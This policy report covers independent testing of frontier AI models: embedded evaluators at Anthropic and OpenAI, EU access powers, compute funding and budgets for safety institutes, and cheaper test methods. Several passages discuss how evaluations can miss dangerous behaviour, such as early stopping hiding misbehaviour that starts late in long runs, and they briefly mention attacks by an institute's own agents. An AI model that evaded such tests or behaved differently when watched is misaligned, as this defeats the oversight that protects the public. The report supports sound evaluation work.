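An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host such evaluators permanently and let them publish without editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the approach too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

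Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks, as evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the team's work.

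METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has a narrower assignment and needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

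OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to selected models, training data and monitoring records, and OpenAI will supply the computing capacity. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. This seems right, because OpenAI tailors access to each evaluation, and an employee's access isn't usually so narrow.

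Publication was the hardest point to settle. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how this dependence can affect a report even when the developer has no veto over it. Reuters found that the investigators' planned two days at OpenAI became six days over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they said that in deciding how to draft and redact the report,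 they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) had already asked OpenAI whether it restricted the investigators' access to information.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The largest difference is that a bank can't choose its regulator or dismiss the examiners. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, calls for full editorial control, several evaluators at each company and no payment that depends on the findings. Developers could accept all of these conditions and still pick evaluators they expected to be lenient. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) now proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.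 Such a law could remove some of that choice if it let somebody else appoint the evaluators.

### The European Commission's legal power

The EU has gone further than Britain or the United States in making access a legal duty. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also evaluate a model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

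The Commission can ask for access through an interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It must give reasons and set a deadline, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

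The Commission can use Article 92 only on one of the two grounds, so the article doesn't provide for routine testing before release. An investigation that starts after a warning may be too late for a model that is already on sale. The Code of Practice covers earlier tests but specifies only "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to make this more precise, from black-box access with minimal information for a minor update to white-box access with comprehensive information for a model with much greater abilities. If the Commission adopted something similar, developers would know in advance which tools to build, and institutes elsewhere could ask for the same ones.

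Fines can force a company to open an interface but can't make its engineers helpful. METR and Redwood had trouble getting complete transcripts even from a developer that had invited them. The Commission would need people who could tell when material was missing, and a secure place to store what it obtained.

### Whose premises are better?

Developers' first argument for keeping model weights in-house is that every institute with a copy would be another place to steal them from. Testing at the developer is also more practical, because the developer already has the chips, a working copy of the model and the engineers who understand it. When experiments needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major developers have, OpenAI has used outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments. This saves effort, but a reviewer can easily overlook a test that nobody ran.

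Anthropic makes a similar argument about publication. METR reported in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says redactions limited the detail METR could give. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defends them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped others speed up. Both reasons may be true, but the public can't tell how much each mattered. A government official with the right clearance could read the full version, which gives an institute an advantage over a private evaluator.

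Evaluators argue that a tester working on a developer's premises doesn't fully control the test, because the developer can watch the questions, delay a login or end the arrangement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if testers lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Apollo Research's earlier paper suggested protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work but left the technical details open.

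An institute can divide its testing among several places. If 50 of its 1,000 questions are classified, it can send the other 950 through a pre-release interface and keep the 50 for a cleared facility. It can examine the model's internal states with the developer's tools, and send a few staff to the company to study its monitoring. After release, it can repeat some of the unclassified questions from an account the developer doesn't recognise, which would give it some chance of noticing if the public model differs from the one it tested.

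An institute on a limited budget should therefore probably wait to buy a cluster for closed weights until a developer agrees to supply them or a law requires it to. A small secure facility with its own records, cleared staff and a protected connection to several developers would be useful straight away, and the institute could add chips to it later.

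## How institutes can obtain funded and reserved compute

An AI safety institute can get compute from a reserved share of a national supercomputer, a cloud budget, its own cluster, donations, or fees charged to developers. Most institutes will need more than one source. They should probably secure cash for tokens and rented machines first, because it covers the widest range of tests and they can spend it without waiting for a donor or a supercomputer operator.

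| Route | Continuity | Peak capacity | Security | Independence | Cost to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved share of a national machine | Good, if the amount is fixed | Very high, if the operator makes room | Good, with special terms | High from developers, lower from the ministry | Little or nothing |
| Cloud budget | Depends on the yearly budget | High, except when everyone wants chips | Varies with the supplier | Fairly high, though some suppliers also develop AI | Market price, but only for what it uses |
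| Dedicated cluster | About five years | Fixed | Potentially the best | Highest | High if the chips are often idle |
| Donated hardware time or credits | Depends on the donor | Potentially very high | With credits, the donor handles every prompt | Lowest | Free, apart from staff |
| Developer fees | Good for a levy, poor for charges per test | Whatever the money buys | Depends on what the money buys | Depends on who sets the fee | None, apart from collecting them |

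### Britain's reserved track

The dedicated AIRR track that DSIT promised AISI in 2025 is valuable because AISI decides for itself how to use it, and can drop one test and start another on the same day.

But DSIT didn't specify AISI's share in chips, GPU-hours or as a percentage. It also promised the Sovereign AI Unit dedicated access and reserved part of the AIRR for new kinds of chip, again without giving amounts. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much compute AISI would get if all three uses needed more.

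DSIT doesn't appear to have published how much capacity AISI has received since July 2025 either, so AISI may be using its track heavily or hardly at all. Researchers had been using many of the AIRR's new chips for six months by that July.

A guarantee that doesn't specify an amount of compute is worth least when the institute needs chips urgently. Suppose AISI needs 64 chips for three weeks, starting on Monday. That is 32,256 GPU-hours, or about $65,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If AISI can't predict whether the operator will offer 64 chips or 16, it has to arrange a cloud contract for all 64, so the guarantee hardly reduces the money it must set aside. For research that can wait a month, the guarantee is worth the full price of whatever hours AISI eventually gets.

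A yearly total of GPU-hours would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't specify how many chips are available at once. About 560,000 GPU-hours could mean 64 chips all year, which suits hosting a model for agents, or 1,000 chips for 23 days, which suits large experiments. DSIT could promise AISI 2 million GPU-hours a year, about 4 per cent of what Isambard-AI can supply, with up to 500 chips at two days' notice. It could also promise to pay for cloud machines whenever the operator failed to deliver, so that AISI could plan its tests around a reliable supply.

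AISI may have received more under an open promise than it would have under a fixed amount, because nobody in 2025 knew how many tokens testers would need in 2030, and a cautious official asked for a number might have chosen a small one. But AISI is part of DSIT, so it can hardly sue the department or complain loudly if the capacity doesn't arrive. The guarantee is also a policy rather than a law, and DSIT plans to rewrite the roadmap in 2030. If DSIT published a yearly figure, Parliament could at least ask why it had fallen.

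### How a fixed percentage would behave

DSIT could instead reserve a fixed percentage of the AIRR for testing. At 5 per cent, AISI would have had about 1 AI exaFLOPS in 2025, and would have 21 in 2030 if DSIT meets its target. Testing capacity would then grow with the national programme, and AISI wouldn't have to bargain for it every year.

Whether 5 per cent would be the right amount in 2030 depends on how fast the need for testing grows, which has little to do with how fast Britain buys supercomputers. The table assumes that 5 per cent is exactly enough in 2025 and that the AIRR grows by about 82 per cent every year. All figures are in AI exaFLOPS.

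| Year | Whole AIRR | 5 per cent share | Need, if it grows 50 per cent a year | Need, if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2027 | 70 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 2030 | 420 | 21 | 8 | 34 |

Under the same rule, AISI could have over two and a half times the compute it needs by 2030, or less than two-thirds of it. It is plausible that its needs will double every year, because AISI has already raised the token limit in some tests from 2.5 million to 50 million, although much of that growth would run on developers' chips.

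Giving the institute a percentage of spending would work less well than giving it a percentage of capacity. If a government spent £500 million on a supercomputer in one year and £50 million a year on running it for the next four, a 5 per cent rule would give the institute £25 million and then £2.5 million a year. The institute would have to hire people and then dismiss them, even though models would keep arriving at the same rate. Averaging over the five years would give it a steady £7 million a year.

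One per cent of the Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure, an extreme case, would be $460 million, or 46 times what the American institute gets in a year. But the Pentagon asked for the money in a separate package outside the annual budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular*. If Congress rejected the package, the 1 per cent share would provide no money. House appropriators called this way of funding defence "risky and uncoordinated", and argued that recurring needs belong in annual budgets. Funding for testing belongs there too, because testing has to continue in years when nobody buys a supercomputer.

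An institute that is given a share of a machine also needs money for staff to use it. Five per cent of India's 38,000 GPUs would be 1,900 chips, worth about $33 million a year at $2 per GPU-hour. India's original plan set aside only about $2.5 million over five years for safe and trusted AI, too little to hire enough people to keep those chips busy with useful tests.

A minimum would fix some of these problems:

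*reserved GPU-hours = the larger of the minimum and (percentage × the machine's yearly GPU-hours)*

If the institute were entitled to 2 million GPU-hours a year or 2 per cent of a system's supply, whichever is larger, it would get 2 million on Isambard-AI, where 2 per cent is only about 950,000. On a system that supplied 200 million GPU-hours a year, it would get 4 million. The institute could give a week's notice of any hours it didn't need, so that scientists could use them and the operator wouldn't have to explain why so many chips were idle.

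### Renting or owning the chips

A cloud budget lets an institute choose chips that suit its workload, but makes it depend on companies with their own interests. Google, for instance, sells cloud computing and develops the Gemini models, so an institute might not want to keep all its attacks on Gemini on Google's servers. Using two suppliers would reduce this risk and let the institute switch to the other if one ran out of chips.

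Owning a cluster costs less than renting one only if the institute keeps it busy. Suppose 64 chips cost $40,000 each, including their servers and connections, last five years, and need $250,000 a year for electricity, space and repairs. The cluster would cost about $760,000 a year. Renting 64 chips all year at $2 per GPU-hour would cost $1.12 million, so owning is cheaper if the chips are busy more than 68 per cent of the time. The institute in the earlier example needed 64 chips only when several models arrived together, which was less than 12 per cent of the year. Renting them only for those weeks would cost about $130,000.

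Security is the better reason to own chips. A developer that wouldn't put an unreleased model's weights on a shared supercomputer might let an institute keep them on its own machines in a locked room. That favours owning a small cluster, sized for one or two large models, and renting other capacity. A government can also pay for a cluster with a single grant, but it has to find money to replace the hardware about five years later, when the minister who announced the cluster may have left office.

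### Nvidia's pledge and developers' credits

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia pledged $250 million worth of compute to Britain over five years, according to the broadcaster CNA. The compute, worth $50 million a year, is for testing the safety of agents and researching safeguards. If Nvidia values a GPU-hour at $2, the pledge would supply 25 million GPU-hours a year, about half of what Isambard-AI can deliver. At $4, it would supply 12.5 million.

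CNA's report names only university programmes as recipients of the donation: an Oxford-led project called BOLD, robotics safety at Imperial College, and work at University College London. BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn and work alongside people. This research may produce better tests and train people whom AISI later hires, but it doesn't give AISI chips for testing a new model at short notice. AISI could still receive part of the donation, since CNA's list may be incomplete.

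Nvidia's recent history also shows why an institute shouldn't depend on a donation for its core work. Jensen Huang, the chief executive who announced the pledge, resigned on 12 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days, and that Huang returned 11 days after resigning, after President Trump lobbied the board. There is no sign that this affected the pledge. But over five years, the company could change leaders or have bad years, and a new chief executive might have wanted to spend the $50 million a year differently.

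OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British government credits for using their models. HM Treasury announced up to £200 million of these credits for the new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive £100 million of public money. The lab will mainly use the models rather than test them. techUK describes the gift as credits "and access", and the access may be more valuable than the credits if it includes models the companies don't offer to ordinary customers.

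Credits are worth less than their face value. At $1.30 to the pound and $5 per million tokens, £200 million would buy 52 trillion tokens, enough for 1,300 rounds of the $200,000 test described earlier, which is probably more than any biosecurity lab would need. The lab also can't use the credits to hire a biologist or rent a server for an open-weight model, and presumably can't spend Anthropic's share on OpenAI's models. If computation costs the companies a fifth of the public price, a gift with a face value of $260 million would cost them $52 million.

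### The conflict of interest

One objection to these gifts is that an institute shouldn't depend on the companies whose products it judges. A developer that dislikes a report could decline to renew the institute's credits. Even without a threat, staff who know that next year's credits depend on the developer might soften their wording or postpone an awkward test. The developer can also tell the public that it supports independent safety work, whatever that work finds.

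This is a serious objection, although AISI already faces similar pressure because it needs developers' goodwill for early access. Credits also create a practical problem. An institute has to identify itself to spend a developer's credits, so the developer can recognise its account and could treat it differently from an ordinary customer's.

Nvidia has less reason to care whether a particular model passes a test, because it sells chips to most of the large developers. However, it would lose a great deal if test results led governments to restrict the training of very large models. An institute funded by Nvidia could probably publish a harsh report on one chatbot without much trouble, but might hesitate to recommend a general slowdown.

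A company that donates computing could sign a binding contract for the full period, or hand over the hardware at the start, so that it couldn't stop the supply after a bad report. A body such as UKRI could combine gifts from several companies and allocate them without telling the donors which tests used their gifts. This works better for hardware than for credits, because a developer handles every prompt sent to its model. Institutes could also publish the size and terms of each gift and limit any one donor to, say, 10 per cent of their computing.

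An institute should also use its own money, through an ordinary account, when it retests a donor's public model. It should keep enough cash to replace donations for six months, which is a fairly cheap way to stay able to refuse them. If donors supplied $2.5 million worth of tokens a year, the reserve would be $1.25 million.

With those protections, donated capacity seems acceptable for research that can stop without much harm, such as developing a new test. It is a poor basis for deciding whether a donor's next model is safe to release.

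### Charging developers

A government could require developers by law to pay for testing, so that institutes would not depend on their generosity. The simplest version is a charge per test. If an institute charged $1 million per model and tested ten models, it would collect $10 million. If it tested only six the next year, its income would fall by 40 per cent while its salaries stayed the same. Charging per test would also make developers the institute's customers. Where testing is voluntary, as it is in Britain and the United States, the charge would give developers a new reason to refuse it.

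A levy on the whole industry avoids most of these problems. If the large developers had combined annual sales of $50 billion, a levy of 0.05 per cent would raise $25 million a year, regardless of what the institute tested or found. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is already funded this way, by fees from the firms it regulates. A levy would be harder to collect from a foreign developer that publishes an open-weight model and sells little in the country, but the institute would still have to test its model.

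US agencies must normally pass the money they collect, including fees, to the Treasury unless Congress allows them to keep it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related* (2026), a draft spending bill, would let the International Trade Administration keep and use $12 million in fees and the Bureau of Industry and Security keep payments for materials and services. Both agencies are in the Department of Commerce, like the testing centre, so Congress could add a similar provision for the centre.

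Governments may use fee income as an excuse to withdraw public money. NIST, state governments and client fees together fund a network of centres that advise small manufacturers. The Trump administration has proposed ending NIST's $175 million contribution and putting the network on "an entirely self-supporting basis", according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The House's draft budget keeps the full $175 million, so the cut may not happen. But a testing institute that relied entirely on fees would have trouble testing models whose developers couldn't or wouldn't pay.

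Private testers can also charge developers, and the British government plans to develop a market in independent AI assurance. techUK, which is helping to deliver the plan, points out that the October 2026 Budget gave it no dedicated funding. A government scheme for buying research from British companies now covers assurance, which may bring private testers some work.

### The American centre's budget

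Congress funds American agencies in two steps. It first authorises a programme, which gives the programme a legal basis and often a recommended budget, but no money. It then appropriates the money, normally every year.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is twice the maximum that Congress provided for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the proposal because he thought nobody could yet know the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. The cap could matter as much as the money, because the centre needs people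 who can design tests to make good use of extra tokens.

A legal basis would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or change its purpose. The bill would also give the centre its fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill may not pass, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte had also been working with a Democrat, Lori Trahan, on a wider AI bill that would give the centre a legal basis. Lau and colleagues report that she is revising that bill and may proceed without him.

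The Trump administration has asked for more money than the House bill would authorise. The House Science Committee puts the request for 2027 at $27 million, while *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives $28 million, up from $11 million. The NIST figure seems to be higher because it includes about $0.9 million of general adjustments that the committee did not count as the centre's. About $11 million of the increase would expand the testing of American and foreign systems, and $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of advanced models. The request also includes 34 new AI posts. If each cost $200,000 a year, they would take $6.8 million, leaving over $9 million of the increase for computing and everything else.

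This request is striking because the administration wants to cut NIST's overall budget by 28 per cent, not counting projects that members of Congress added for their own districts. The administration apparently sees the centre as a priority, or at least as the part of NIST most worth keeping.

Congress hasn't agreed to the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft bill on 12 November. The bill's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, well above the administration's request, but no separate amount for the centre, so the centre's share could stay small even if NIST is well funded. The committee's chair had not said when, or whether, the committee would debate the draft, and temporary government funding was due to run out on 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B,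 Below $59.1B Request* (2026).

The wording of the final law will matter as well as the amount. For 2026, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI, according to Federal Budget IQ. Within that sum it allowed "up to" $10 million to expand the centre, as MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B 'Minibus' Funding Deal* reports. NIST could therefore have given the centre much less than $10 million without breaking that instruction. The same law gave some protection by barring agencies from cutting a programme's staff or funding by more than 5 per cent without approval from Congress. Changing "up to" to "no less than" would protect the centre better at no extra cost.

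### What money hasn't fixed

More money wouldn't stabilise the centre's leadership or make it publish its results. The centre hired a director in April 2026, and the government fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

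The claim that officials were asked to answer informally to a White House office is harder to judge, because its sources are anonymous and the White House didn't respond to specific questions about the centre. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, worries that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

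Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen would itself be dangerous. But the centre could publish a summary and send the full report to cleared members of Congress, so the danger doesn't explain why it would stop publishing altogether.

An institute inside a government department can still publish its findings. AISI is part of a ministry too, and it published an embarrassing account of its own agents' attacks a week after discovering them. The difference may be due to leadership and habit, which a law can only partly influence, but Congress could give the director a fixed term, set a deadline for publishing results, and require the centre to tell Congress when anyone outside it asks for a finding to be changed. These measures would cost little and would probably do more for the centre's independence than doubling its budget.

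OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Such funding would be less troubling than a gift of credits, because Congress would decide the amount and OpenAI couldn't take it back. The request also suggests that at least one large developer sees some advantage in a stronger public tester.

### A sample budget for a mid-sized institute

The sample institute below has a budget of $25 million a year and tests about a dozen important models in that time. Its budget is close to what the administration has requested for the American centre and about a third of the British institute's £60 million. The figures are assumptions based on the earlier unit costs of $2 per hour for GPUs, $5 per hour for large servers and $200,000 a year per staff member.

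| Item | What it covers | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model use | 15 standard rounds at $200,000; 4 rounds of 5,000 long attempts at $100 each | $5.0m | 20% |
| Reserved GPUs | 64 chips all year, plus extra for retraining and busy weeks | $1.3m | 5% |
| Sandbox machines | 20 large servers all year, storage and network monitoring | $1.3m | 5% |
| Engineers and other staff | 65 people | $13.0m | 52% |
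| Outside experts | Cyber ranges, human baselines and expert grading | $1.9m | 8% |
| Secure facility | Protected rooms, connections and staff clearances | $1.0m | 4% |
| Reserve | Late invoices, sudden releases and lost donations | $1.5m | 6% |

The 64 chips can run four copies of a trillion-parameter model. The extra chips allow one day of full retraining each month on 176 GPUs. When several models arrive at the same time, they also allow two weeks with another 112 GPUs. The staff include about 40 engineers and machine-learning researchers, with specialists in biology and security, people to monitor the agents at night, and managers.

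GPUs take only 5 per cent of this budget. Free access to a national supercomputer would save the institute at most $1.3 million a year, although it might also provide more capacity at peak times than any cloud company would promise. Free tokens for half of the institute's model use would save $2.5 million. A hardware donation the size of Nvidia's, at $50 million a year, would be almost 40 times the institute's GPU spending, and the institute would need many more researchers to use it.

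Cutting the budget to $10 million, about what the American centre gets now, would reduce staffing most. Keeping the same tokens, GPUs and sandboxes would cost $7.6 million. The remaining $2.4 million would pay for 12 people, with nothing left for ranges or a secure facility. The institute would have to run far fewer tests, and might do better to focus on two or three dangers and leave the rest to other countries' institutes.

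The budget line for model use is the least certain because it assumes that a long attempt costs $100, including a monitor. If the most capable new model cost $2,500 per attempt, as Mythos Preview might at its full input price, a round of 5,000 attempts would cost $12.5 million, half the budget. The institute could run only 600 attempts, which would use up its reserve, or ask the developer for free access. Free access would be hard to refuse in that situation, so the institute would do well to agree on the terms before the model arrives.

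## How institutes can share tests and reduce their cost

A small institute can avoid much of the cost of testing by screening models cheaply, stopping some runs early and using other countries' work. These methods are good enough for many comparisons between models, but they are riskier when the danger is rare, because each leaves some models or runs only partly tested.

### A cheap first screen

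According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test will inform and ask which results would change it. INESIA then recommends running lightweight tests and going deeper only where those show a signal.

The institute should set the threshold for further testing before it sees any results. For example, it might fully test any model that solves at least 3 of 20 screening tasks. Otherwise, staff on a tight budget may be tempted to raise the threshold once they know how many models have reached it.

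Suppose 100 modified versions of open-weight models appear in a year, and five of them are dangerous. A full test of one version costs $20,000, as in the earlier cost example, and a screen with 20 tasks and five attempts at each costs $1,000. The table assumes that a full test catches every dangerous version, that the strict screen has an 80 per cent chance of catching each one, and that the looser screen has a 95 per cent chance.

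| Approach | Versions fully tested | Total cost | Chance of missing at least one dangerous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 100 | $2.0m | 0% |
| Strict screen | 15 | $0.4m | 67% |
| Looser screen | 40 | $0.9m | 23% |

The strict screen saves $1.6 million but will probably let a dangerous version through. The looser one costs $500,000 more and cuts that risk by two-thirds. These detection rates are invented, and to estimate its own, an institute would have to fully test some versions that fell below the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the screen's mistakes are independent. Versions made from the same original model may share a hidden ability, in which case the screen could miss all five.

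Screening tests are especially likely to miss some dangerous models. A screen that stopped at 2 million tokens would miss a model that can complete "The Last Ones", which takes at least 30 million tokens. A screen that counted refusals as failures would have rated Claude Fable 5 harmless. A model retrained on virology papers might score no higher than before on a screen made up of hacking tasks.

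An institute can reduce these risks by screening for each danger separately, with safeguards turned off where possible, and by including a few long attempts. Three attempts of 50 million tokens each would add at most $750 per version. The institute should skip the screen for the most capable new models, since it already has good reason to test them fully.

The institute should also retest a model after a material change, such as new parameters, weaker safeguards or additional tools. It can repeat the screen and run only the full tests whose results the change might affect. If a developer gives its model a web browser, the institute should repeat the agent tests but can probably skip the written questions about viruses. Developers don't always announce changes, so routine screening is also useful. Screening 15 important models every three months would cost $60,000 a year.

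### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues developed EarlyEval, a method that saves money within each run. An agent often keeps working after its result is clear. In one software repair, the agent made the correct one-line change at step 23, then ran further checks for 22 more steps.

To prepare the method, a tester collects finished runs by other agents on the same tasks. A program cuts each run into partial runs and describes each one in numbers, such as how many files the agent has edited, how often it has repeated an action and which errors have occurred. If the benchmark includes a correct solution, the program also measures how much the agent's work overlaps with it. The tester then uses the known outcomes to train two small statistical models, one to predict success and one to predict failure.

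While a new agent works on a task, the software recalculates both predictions after every step. If either probability reaches a set threshold, such as 95 per cent, it stops the run and records the predicted outcome. Each prediction takes under a millisecond on an ordinary processor, so it adds a negligible amount to the cost of the test.

Shi and colleagues tried this on over 21,000 finished runs, each time leaving the agent under test out of the training data. For TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, they also left out either every run with the same model or every run with the same scaffolding. Toolathlon tests how well agents use many different software tools.

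| Benchmark | Finished runs | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Average error in an agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7,805 | 26% | 33% | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 6,757 | 25% | 43% | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffolding | 6,757 | 18% | 29% | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 7,116 | 23% | 44% | 0.9 points |

A $715 pass over SWE-bench Verified with Claude 5 would cost roughly $220 less. A threshold of 75 per cent saved 63 per cent of the steps on that benchmark, but the average error rose to 4.1 points.

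Failures were easier to predict than successes. On TerminalBench with unfamiliar scaffolding, only 69 per cent of the runs that the software stopped because it predicted success had really succeeded. Shi and colleagues recommend the method for repeated tests during development, but say that published scores should still come from complete runs. The method can't help with a new benchmark, which has no finished runs to learn from.

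### Choosing which runs to pay for

An institute that wants to compare many agents may not be able to afford to run every agent on every task. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) compared ways of spending a limited budget, and a simple method called successive halving did best overall. For example, with eight agents and $240, a tester could spend $10 testing each agent and drop the worst four, spend $20 on each of the remaining four and drop the worst two, then spend $40 on each of the last two and choose the better one.

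Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records of agents attempting tasks from a public leaderboard and replayed the methods on seven benchmarks. Their main example had 34 agent runs on 48 software repairs, which would cost $5,400 to repeat in full. Successive halving made an acceptable choice 80 per cent of the time for $354, or 6.6 per cent of the full cost. Choosing tasks at random cost $756 to reach the same rate.

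An acceptable choice was an affordable agent whose accuracy wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of the best affordable one. This is a lenient standard on a small benchmark. Suppose two agents attempt the same tasks, and one of them wins on all *m* tasks where their results differ. The probability of a result this one-sided, if the agents are equally good, is:

*p = 2 × (1/2)^m*

It takes at least six such wins to get below the usual 5 per cent limit, since five give 6.3 per cent and six give 3.1 per cent. On 48 tasks, six wins are a gap of 12.5 percentage points. One agent trailed the leader by 14.6 points and still counted as acceptable, because it also solved some tasks that the leader didn't.

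Successive halving did less well on stricter measures. With a quarter of the full budget, it picked the best affordable agent only 60.5 per cent of the time on the software repairs, although its choices were on average 1.4 points less accurate than the best. The main results also assume that the tester knows the cost of each task in advance. When the tester did not know these costs, successive halving was the cheapest method on four of the seven benchmarks, down from six and a tie on the seventh.

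Choosing tasks by difficulty can also produce a misleading budget. When Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a tester who ran only medium-difficulty tasks, the tester underestimated the cost of a full software test by 20 per cent. Agents spent more on the hardest tasks, which they usually failed.

### Why accurate rankings can miss severe dangers

Both methods can preserve averages or rankings fairly well, but an institute may care more about a few dangerous successes. At its 95 per cent threshold on SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped 14.4 per cent of runs early and counted them as failures, though 3.3 per cent of those would have succeeded. At the same rates, a round of 20,000 attempts would miss about 95 successes. The average success rate would fall by only about half a percentage point, but if the round contained 20 dangerous successes, all 20 could be among those missed.

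The risk is greater for abilities that no earlier model had. Before Mythos Preview, every attempt at "The Last Ones" had failed. A predictor trained on those attempts would have had no example of success, so the software might have stopped the first complete attack halfway through. Early stopping could also hide misbehaviour that begins late in a run, which matters because the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted at least ten hours.

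Successive halving can drop a dangerous model in the first round. Suppose model A solves 60 per cent of the tasks and never gives useful help with a biological weapon, while model B solves 50 per cent but gives such help in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. A correct ranking puts A first. Running the weapons task 48 times has only a 13 per cent chance of revealing that B gives such help, and raising that chance to 95 per cent takes about 1,000 attempts.

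An institute can still use both methods while it adjusts prompts and tools, then run the final danger tests in full. It should also give every model the most serious tasks, whatever its average score. If it has to stop some danger tests early, it should stop only runs that appear to have succeeded, because staff can read and check them. Stopping only those runs would have saved about 11 per cent of the steps on SWE-bench Verified but almost none on Toolathlon.

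### The three joint exercises

Institutes can also divide a test between them. The international network that Britain coordinates has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three published joint exercises and records what each member did.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models | Differences in the results |
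|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics, reading comprehension and 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore; only the US for the languages | Up to 6.5 points in mathematics before corrections, and 9.4 in reading |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and cyber skills | Singapore for the languages; Australia also ran independent tests | Little scope for comparison on languages, since Singapore ran all the main tests |
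| July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of private data by agents in nine languages, and hacking by two open-weight models | Singapore for fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for hacking | Human and AI graders disagreed on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the language and grader |

The institutes that ran the models presumably supplied or rented the chips. The network doesn't appear to have published the costs, but they were probably small. The hacking part of the third exercise had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At GLM-5.2's rate of 46 cents per million tokens, running all the attempts would cost at most $1,400 per model.

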